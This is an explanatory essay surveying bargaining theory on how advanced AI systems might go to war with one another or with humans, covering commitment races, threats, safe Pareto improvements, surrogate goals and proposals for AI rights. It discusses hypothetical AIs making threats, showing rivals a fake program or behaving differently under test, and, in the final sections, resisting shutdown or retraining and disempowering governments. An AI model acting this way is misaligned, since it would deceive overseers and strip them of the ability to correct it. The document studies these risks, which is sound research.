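The figure of 120 assumes that A dictates the later terms, as the rising side does in Fearon's model. Powell's model allows B a better bargain. A can't credibly promise to take less than the 260 it could get by force, which leaves at most 40 for B. Peace is then worth up to 140 to B, still well below the 190 it could get by fighting. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the value that peace would save. Here peace would save the two sides' combined war costs of 20, while the amount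 A can secure by force rises by 70, from 190 to 260.

B would not attack if the shift were smaller. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, peace would be worth at least 100 + 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 210 to B. This is a reason to worry about sudden jumps in AI capability. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength. As a similar remedy, an AI developer in A's position could share computing power with its rival, provided the developer could not easily take it back.

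An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. Suppose that the stakes are 100, that each side loses 10 by fighting, and that A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first but only 45 per cent of the time if B does. A can then expect 65 from attacking first, and B can expect 45. A peaceful split would have to give them at least 110 in total to keep both from attacking, which is more than there is to share. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot each other in the back. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but they don't help here because the loser never gets another turn. The attacks in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model also disable the rival permanently.

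Fearon thought first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle and seldom cause a war on their own. He considered preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks a rising one, more common. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell adds that secrecy is a poor explanation for some wars. Civil wars often go on for years after both sides have learned how strong and determined the other is. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. If Powell is right, making AI systems more open with one another would prevent some wars but not others, and might occasionally lead one of them to decide that it would rather fight than settle.

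### Clashing demands and hostile preferences

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) adapted this theory to AGIs that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They argue that such agents can end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative for only three plausible reasons: private information they have reason to withhold, an inability to commit to peace, or miscoordination. Their argument that the list is complete is informal and sets aside a few odd cases, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears meeting someone who punishes cooperators.

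Rational agents can miscoordinate even when they have a peaceful deal available and could keep to it, because they can be wrong about each other's strategies. Suppose two equally strong AIs dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each 40, so each expects 10 from fighting. Each must commit to demanding either 60 or 40 before seeing what the other does. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. But if each demands 60 because it wrongly expects the other to demand 40, they fight.

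An AI that is 90 per cent sure the other will demand 40 expects 55 from demanding 60 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10), but only 49 from demanding 40 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40). If both AIs reason this way, they go to war and end up with 10 each. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes how this might happen in practice. Each AI builds a successor that will insist on 60 per cent, and because verifying a rival's actions takes time, neither learns of the other's commitment until it has made its own.

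Some preferences also make peace harder to reach. In the first example, any share for A between 50 and 70 was better for both sides than war. If A dislikes each unit B receives as much as it values a unit of its own, A will want at least 60. If B feels the same way, it will concede at most 60, so no share is better than war for both. Each side now cares only about its lead over the other, and the expected lead doesn't change when each loses 10 units by fighting.

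Clifton and colleagues suggest that training could produce such spite. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's. Natural selection can favour spite in evolutionary models, but these models apply to AI training only by analogy. An AI that learns its values from human behaviour might also pick up biases towards conflict that people would reject on reflection.

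Other preferences also narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. A risk-seeking agent might prefer a 60 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed 60 per cent share. An unforgiving agent would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept less than its preferred settlement. Clifton and colleagues think it quite unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict by its own standards, but milder versions of these preferences would still make the other causes of war more dangerous.

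### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that in many kinds of bargaining, AI systems could face the same incentive to commit first as the drivers in Chicken. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, however outrageous, unless concern for its reputation stops it. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. When two of these agents meet, whichever commits first can control much of what the other does.

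Two AI systems would both do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each stands to lose by waiting, so they may commit while they still understand little. Kokotajlo imagines two young AGIs that modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but differ slightly over what counts as bullying. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

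These two standards can conflict. Suppose the AIs must divide 100 units of a resource, and the first can use all of them but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because the first can use twice as much. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and the second to the Nash standard, their demands add up to about 117. Each regards the other as a bully, and they fight even though both meant only to defend themselves.

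One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an agent faces pressure to commit before it is wise enough to choose well, and that an AGI could be wiser than people in most respects and still make this mistake.

Whether a commitment counts as "early" depends on how much the agent has learned about its rival rather than on clock time, since an agent that has predicted its rival's commitment will adapt to it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) therefore proposed that a superintelligence could make its own commitment before simulating its rival. An update four days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but suggested that the method might still stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

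Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly and was not certain that the problem is big, although in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

### Threats

A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, and making one can benefit the threatener even if it usually fails. Suppose a threatener demands 30, and carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 5 worse off and the target 100 worse off. If the target gives in with probability g, the threatener expects to gain 30g − 5(1 − g), which is positive whenever g is above one in seven. At g = 0.2, the threatener gains an average of 2 but has to carry out the threat four times in five, and the target loses an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 100 = 86. So if carrying out a threat does little harm to the threatener, making it can do great damage for a small gain.

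Once a threat has failed, the threatener only loses by carrying it out, so the target may not believe the threat unless the threatener has bound itself in advance. People are bad at binding themselves in this way. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. An AI might be able to make its threats credible by altering its own code.

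The worst outcomes could come from threats that are carried out, because the threatener chooses the harm because the target dreads it. In an ordinary war, much of the destruction is a by-product, and a side that wants territory would rather capture it intact. But an effective threat against an AI that cares about people would be to make people suffer on as large a scale as possible, which could be worse than extinction if carried out. Kokotajlo remarks that if an AGI with good values ended up in such fights, people would wish they had instead built a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal.

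Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, which may be a reason to expect few among AIs. Kokotajlo answers that both are more common where no authority keeps order, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human bully. He also expects reputation to restrain AIs less if a single threat can be devastating. Fearon notes that a small state may even fight a losing war for the sake of its reputation, to show that it is hard to subjugate, as Finland did against the Soviet Union.

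If a target never gives in, g is zero, and a threatener that knows this has no reason to threaten it. This policy is a good defence as long as the threatener learns of it before committing to the threat. A threatener that has already committed will carry out the threat when the target refuses. Threats are therefore especially dangerous in a commitment race.

### Whether capable agents would disclose and commit

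Very capable AIs may be able to check and keep promises in ways that states cannot. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the AIs could hand over copies of themselves for inspection, or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If such methods worked, private information and broken promises would no longer explain much of the conflict between AIs.

Secrecy might break down by itself. If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest has reason to do so. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker, so the next strongest has reason to follow, and so on. This can fail if the proof also exposes a vulnerability. An agent could then disclose only if the other side promises not to exploit that vulnerability. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* shows mathematically that agents able to make such arrangements always have an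 equilibrium without wasteful conflict.

The result applies to agents that already have these abilities, and Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why real ones might lack them. Becoming transparent could take time and effort, and an AI that devoted them to this might fall fatally behind a rival that used them to gain power. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive war well before they could inspect an opponent's inner workings or design a reliable successor.

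Even much later, computational limits may make it hard to learn how willing a rival is to fight. A large AI civilisation's willingness might depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. The rival would also have to verify that the information it received was true.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives more reasons for doubt. Early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant programs that could read one another's code, but present methods produce systems that are large, messy and opaque. Researchers have struggled for years to explain the behaviour of even a worm with 302 neurons. AIs trained in different ways might also understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history. And an AI that passed an inspection could have secretly changed something in its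 surroundings beforehand. The essay also suggests that AIs might later redesign themselves to be more transparent. The danger would then be greatest early on and fall later, unless the AIs had already made disastrous commitments.

Some safety measures could make AI systems' promises less credible. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that humans can correct them or shut them down. An AI whose overseers can overrule it can't guarantee what it will do next year. *AI Neorealism* warns that militaries relying on such systems might strike pre-emptively if new technology also favoured attack over defence. The overseers could make the promises themselves, but would then face the ordinary problems of human diplomacy.

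A greater ability to commit would also have drawbacks. Clifton and colleagues point out that a partial improvement might embolden those who make threats and so increase total losses. Even agents that are fully transparent about their intentions can miscoordinate if they must commit before they know what others have committed to. AIs that were better at binding themselves would have less to fear from preventive war but more from commitment races. A simple list of causes therefore overstates the case for expecting war, because the causes partly depend on opposite assumptions about how well AIs can commit.

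Conditional commitments could help by specifying what happens if two demands clash. For example, the agents could agree in advance to try another round of bargaining before they fight. DiGiovanni expects AIs to adopt safeguards of this kind, including safe Pareto improvements, by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. Hasty AIs or their human overseers might make crude commitments that rule the safeguards out.

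### Premises without evidence

Human history gives some support to the basic mechanisms, though historians dispute how well they explain particular wars. There is no empirical evidence yet that advanced AIs will weigh their options as the agents in these models do, or that they will be able to make binding promises that rivals can check. It is also unknown whether the ability to wage a devastating war will arrive before the ability to prevent one. Commitment races between powerful AIs remain a theoretical possibility.

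Researchers can begin to test how AI systems reason about commitments. In April 2026 DiGiovanni set out plans to look for cases where current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much the behaviour of current models reveals about future ones.

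## Commitments AI systems could make to one another

A conditional commitment is a binding promise that takes effect only if the other side has made a suitable promise. People already make rough versions. For example, a country could pass a climate law that takes effect only once its neighbours have passed similar laws. AI systems that could read each other's code could go much further, because each could make its behaviour depend on exactly how the other would behave. Most research on the subject is mathematical analysis of what agents could achieve if they had this ability.

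### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how selfish players could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. In the version that DiGiovanni and Clifton quote, the program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

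With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. It works because any plan to cheat would be visible in the program's text before either side moves. The program is also safe to submit, because against an opponent that always defects, it defects too and gets 1, the most any program could get against that opponent. And because it only compares two texts, it avoids an endless loop in which each program tries to predict the other's move.

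The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If one player adds a single space, both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. Companies that train their AI systems separately would never produce identical ones.

Caspar Oesterheld published a sturdier program in 2019. It cooperates with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until at some level the small probability comes up and a simulated program cooperates. Each level above then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain is about 20 levels long on average. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation 5 per cent of the time and averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

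Neither program helps much when there are several good deals and the players prefer different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each assistant expects the other's program to hold out for its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields, both submit programs that never yield, and the users don't meet. The programs can read each other, but that doesn't prevent the failure, because each assistant chooses its program before seeing the other's.

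### Disclosing secrets on conditions

An agent may keep its strength secret because proving it would expose a vulnerability. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and the second country fights if its army is strong. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

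Suppose the first country would gain 5 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 10 from an attack on the wrong place. With even odds of guessing right, its expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike and would gain 5 for certain. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Each country lets a program decide what to reveal and how to act. The second country's program reveals the army's strength only if the first country's program will then carry out an agreed split and not launch the surprise attack. If the first country submits a different program, the second country's program reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least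 what it could secure while the others punished it. They also adapt Oesterheld's method so that the programs need not be identical.

The proof shows that good equilibria exist, but there are usually many, and agents may not settle on the same one. DiGiovanni and Clifton also say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and ability to make commitments that the result requires.

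### Locking in a clash

The ability to make binding commitments also lets AIs lock in incompatible demands. For example, two AIs might each build a successor that insists on 60 per cent of a resource, with neither AI yet able to verify the other's commitment. To avoid this, each AI could add a clause that withdraws its demand if it conflicts with the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, because an AI might fear that a rival would see the clause and exploit it by making a high demand.

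A revocable demand would then work much like the demand for 40 in that example. Two revocable demands could lead to an even split, but a firm demand for 60 would prevail over a revocable one. Each AI would still have a reason to stay firm if it expected the other to give way, and if both stayed firm, they would fight.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to make such clashes less destructive without first settling who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't need to agree on what would have happened otherwise, which is useful because they often disagree about it. For example, if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept an even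 split.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions would do it. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The countries don't know how their commissions will choose.

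The countries can improve matters by giving both commissions new instructions to do without an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash between unarmed commissions is actually worth 1 to each country.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
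|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out once in 16 plays and each country would average 0.75. The new instructions raise the average to 1. Neither country would be worse off under them even if the commissions behaved differently, since no row of the table gets worse. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

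The argument assumes that commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The second assumption requires the commissions to act on their instructions. A commission that secretly cared about the real payoffs would see that a clash had become harmless and would demand the desert every time. Each country therefore needs a way to know what the other's commission is really trying to achieve.

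*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a "token game", which lets players make commitments without having to inspect each other's reasoning. The players write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to bring about a particular real outcome for each combination of moves. Anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise, so a court could enforce it, or a player who broke it could lose its reputation.

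Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the method to a version of Chicken. Each driver loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this alone, but the two can agree on it and share the 8 through a side payment. If one writes "dare" and the other writes "swerve", they now get 5 and 3 respectively. If both write "swerve", they get 4 each. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash only five times in twelve, for an average of −2 each.

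Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the drivers should play as they did before. They deliberately keep some risk of a crash, because removing it and changing nothing else would give both more reason to write "dare".

### Surrogate goals

An AI that cares about people might face threats to hurt them. It can give itself or its successor an additional goal that matters to nobody, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and respond to threats against the file as it would to threats against people. If someone carries out a threat against the file, only the file is lost. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a blog post the following year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently.

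The threatener needs a reason to switch to threatening the file. In the earlier example, it demanded 30, succeeded a fifth of the time and lost 5 whenever it carried out the threat, so it gained 2 on average while the target lost 86. If threatening the file works just as often but the threatener loses only 4 when it carries out the threat, its average gain rises to 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8, so it prefers to threaten the file. The target also does better, because it loses only what it hands over, an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6.

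The target has to give in exactly as often as before. If it gave in less often, the threatener would go back to threatening people, and if it gave in more often, it would lose more than necessary. The discount also has to be set carefully, because making threats easier to carry out could attract threateners who would otherwise have made no threats. DiGiovanni suggests that the discount can be very small if the threatener is sure how the target will respond, and larger if the threatener needs compensation for its doubts. He also notes that the AI needs only a credible policy for responding to threats, not a general change in its values.

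Surrogate goals are attractive in practice because one side might adopt them alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral improvement, and only one player needs to be able to make commitments.

### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original demands but adds a fallback in case they clash with another agent's. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, are bargaining over the values of a successor. A demands 50 per cent of the influence over those values, whatever happens. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so without a fallback the device goes off.

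Before submitting these programs, each AI could add a clause that takes effect only if the other AI's program has one too. The program would then still make its original demand, but if that demand is refused, it would propose that both AIs try to take over without using doomsday devices. Because the two proposals match, the AIs would fight an ordinary struggle for power and no doomsday device would be used.

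This is still a bad outcome, but it is better for both AIs than the original one, and neither has conceded anything, since A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. More ambitious fallbacks would avoid fighting altogether. The AIs could simulate a war and honour the result, or hold a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though with important differences.

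### Why an agent might agree

An improvement that benefits everyone can still fail if each agent fears that accepting it will weaken its own position. DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for conditions under which each agent would want a renegotiation program for selfish reasons. They allow the agents to hold mistaken beliefs about each other, because such beliefs cause the clashes.

An agent can add a renegotiation clause to the program it would have submitted anyway. It gains if the two programs' proposals match, and falls back on its original program if the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different. The agent therefore never does worse by adding the clause, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for doing so. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent agent will choose to renegotiate.

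The agents still have to propose the same fallback, which could recreate the original dispute. One proposed solution has each program list every outcome it would accept in place of a clash. If the lists overlap, a rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome would improve on for both sides. In the meeting example, the first assistant can list slots 1 and 3, and the second can list slots 2 and 3. They then meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing. The first assistant gives up nothing by listing slot 3, because if the second also lists slot 1, the rule picks slot 1. But if the first assistant also listed slot 2, the second would have a reason to leave slot 1 off its list.

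DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent does at least as well as in its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In a dispute over 100 units, an agent's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing while its rival gets everything. The guarantee therefore prevents any war that would leave both sides worse off than surrender. If war would leave each side at −50, each gets at least 0 instead. But if war would leave each side with 10, as in the example of the two demands for 60 per cent, the guarantee does not prevent it, because 10 is already more than 0.

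The result also assumes that agents can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. In the 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the method as published offers the fallback even to an opponent that responds by bargaining harder, so the opponent has little to lose by doing so. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't respond this way would probably fix the problem, but this still needs a formal check.

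### Choosing between improvements

Many disputes have several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. If the desert could also go peacefully to one country whenever the two demands clashed, that country would prefer this to the original scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an agent can gain even by accepting whichever improvement the other side proposes, because the best improvements avoid war and so usually help everyone.

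Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common the problem is in 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine possible moves per player. New instructions to representatives, as in the desert example, produced a safe improvement in about 6 per cent of the games, and the players almost always had the same favourite. Token games without payments produced a safe improvement in 9 per cent. Allowing side payments raised the figure to 46 per cent, but in most of these games only one player could gain. The players had different favourites and something to bargain over in about 8 per cent of all games. Payments therefore make safe improvements much more common, but they also give players more to disagree about. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the figures are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how many wars the methods could prevent.

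An outsider can make improvement possible in almost any game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total. Take Chicken with the same payoffs as before but without the option to concede. The drivers agree to write down their choices but always swerve in reality, which is worth 3 to each. If only one writes "dare", side payments between them reproduce the usual results. If both write "dare", each pays an outsider 12 and ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, as after a real crash. The drivers therefore have the same reasons for caution, but nobody crashes and the outsider collects 24.

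The drivers sell the right to this money in advance. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the outsider gets paid once in 36 games on average, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which the drivers share. This works only if the outsider can't influence how the drivers play and if payments can substitute for what the drivers would lose in a crash. Two AIs fighting for survival may have nothing comparable to pay with.

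### Higher demands and bad timing

A safe Pareto improvement might lead an AI to start with a higher demand because it knows that a clash will be harmless, much as insurance can make people careless. The other side would foresee this and might refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two standards that the other side could insist on. Participation independence requires an AI to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not join.

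An AI can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose it demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. The AI satisfies participation independence because its demand doesn't depend on the counterpart's choice. It fails the other standard because it chose 60 expecting protection, and if the counterpart stays out, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. Researchers don't yet know which standard AIs would need to meet.

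The order of decisions matters for the same reason. An AI that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal has reason to be careful, because it already cares about the goal that threats will target, whereas an AI that sets them first can be reckless with a goal it doesn't yet value. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that renegotiation doesn't depend on both sides choosing at the same moment, but that this needs more careful checking.

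Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. A rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would do this if a war had killed every human who could approve. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people. The exception would need precise wording, since a misaligned AI might try to pass off other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

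More capable AIs might work all this out for themselves, but DiGiovanni and his colleagues found the models they had used by the time they wrote the agenda "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The models did help with some conceptual tasks. This is an informal impression, and developers have released stronger models since. The researchers also propose tests for particular errors, such as rejecting an improvement because of a confused argument about the other side's incentives, or treating disputed parts of the theory as settled.

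### Proving which code is running

In all the schemes that depend on reading code, an agent can show its rival a cooperative program while running a different one. Even if the rival receives a true copy, other copies may be running elsewhere with different instructions. If the rival tests the copy in a simulation, the program may detect the test and behave differently than it would outside. Disclosing the real program is also risky, because its text may reveal secrets it was supposed to protect.

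DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways to protect an agent's private information. The agent could keep the code that governs its strategy separate from the code that holds the private information, and show only the first. Or both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other fully and report only what the commitments allowed, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out more. Both sides would still have to trust the box and be sure the copies were genuine. An independent company that hosted both systems and kept records of what they ran could provide some assurance, but the agents would then depend on that company.

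Another obstacle is that present AI systems are opaque. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could implement their program, with learned strategies filling in the parts that choose actions, but that developers might have to coordinate to make their systems' commitments readable to each other.

Renegotiation is particularly demanding, because an agent has to show what it would have done if its rival had made different commitments. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals will be easier to check. An AI might only have to prove that it had changed its goal and left all its bargaining decisions to the changed system.

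The most practical reply, from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, is to rely on promises that others can check by watching what happens. Token games don't require access to anyone's code, so companies and states could use them as well as AIs. But someone must be able to punish a broken promise afterwards. This is realistic for a trade dispute under a functioning legal system, and much less so if one side could permanently disable the other by breaking its promise.

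## Conflict and trade between humans and AI systems

Humans have no source code for an AI to read, so most of the commitments that AIs might make to one another would not work between AIs and people. They would have to keep the peace by older means, such as deterrence, trade and law. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein starts from the bargaining model, in which fighting wastes resources, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer. He argues that humans and AIs would often lack the conditions that human enemies need to reach such a deal.

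### Why humans and AIs might fail to agree

Goldstein assumes that the AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. He expects the goals to conflict because AI systems learn their goals indirectly in training and because more power and resources help with almost any goal.

The AIs would also have to act together. Goldstein imagines them holding online votes, pooling money in cryptocurrencies and going on strike, and later paying for their own police forces. But they might not need a government to fight a war. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely coordinated AIs could fight as guerrillas inside a weak state.

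Such a war could start because the two sides disagreed about who would win. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and some weapons would harm only one side, such as a virus that kills people but doesn't damage data centres. The two sides could still reach a deal despite this uncertainty if they drew the same conclusions from it. But Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, because AIs may analyse evidence differently and many people may never take AIs seriously as opponents. If human leaders were certain of victory and the AIs thought the odds were even, a deal could satisfy both only if a war would destroy more than a third of what was at stake.

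Growing AI power could also tempt humans to attack AIs while they can still win, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous kind of shift, and Goldstein thinks they are likely because larger models have sometimes gained abilities abruptly and because AIs may speed up their own development.

Some compromises would shift the balance of power between humans and AIs. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AIs in every later dispute, and letting the AIs improve themselves would weaken humans. Goldstein compares such concessions to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next war.

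### Missing focal points

Many wars stay within limits. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in a third country but did not attack each other's territory. Goldstein explains such limits with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can coordinate without speaking if one option stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, people who must all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as focal points.

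Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. As in the earlier Stag Hunt, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. A limit that both sides recognise can make each confident that the other will hold back.

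Most limits on warfare work because each side could retaliate if the other broke them. An army that spares enemy civilians hopes that the enemy will spare its own. AIs may have no cities and no civilians, since any AI could join the fighting. Their data centres may be in human cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing people. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires some way to match one side's actions with the other's.

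The lack of focal points better explains how a war between humans and AIs might escalate than why one would start. In the bargaining model, the prospect of a more destructive war leaves more room for a peaceful deal. Missing focal points might therefore make these wars worse without making them more frequent.

### Remedies and the limits of the model

Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, war games, and research into how AI systems reason to reduce disagreement about strength. Limits on how fast AIs improve, and especially on AIs that improve other AIs, would slow the shift in power. Governments could create focal points by separating military AIs from civilian ones, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Governments could also publish a "price list" naming the computing cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed a given human city.

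Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He bases this on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another.

Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different architectures so that they find it harder to unite against humans, but a state of their own would help them unite. The AIs might also fight over a cap on AI progress.

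The analysis applies only while the two sides are roughly matched. Goldstein compares a vastly stronger AI to a person who steps on an anthill and loses almost nothing. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 0.1 per cent of the stakes by fighting, it would accept no less than 99.8 per cent of the stakes in a deal. Both sides could still prefer such a deal to war, but it would leave humans with almost nothing.

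### The case for giving AIs rights

Trade is another of Goldstein's remedies, because trading partners lose more by going to war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose encouraging trade by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have. Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), has made a separate case for AI property rights.

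Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. A developer whose system shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is gone. The system also has reason to disempower police and governments, because they would side with the developer. Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that an AI might attack people because it sees them as a threat to its existence, and that other researchers have neglected this motive.

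In Salib and Goldstein's starting game, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each pair of payoffs, the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
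| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does: it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is an assumption. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that Chicken or a Stag Hunt might describe the situation, and say they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve. If each side depended so heavily on the other that destroying a peaceful partner had a payoff of only 2,000, the game would be a Stag Hunt, and peace would be possible without new rights.

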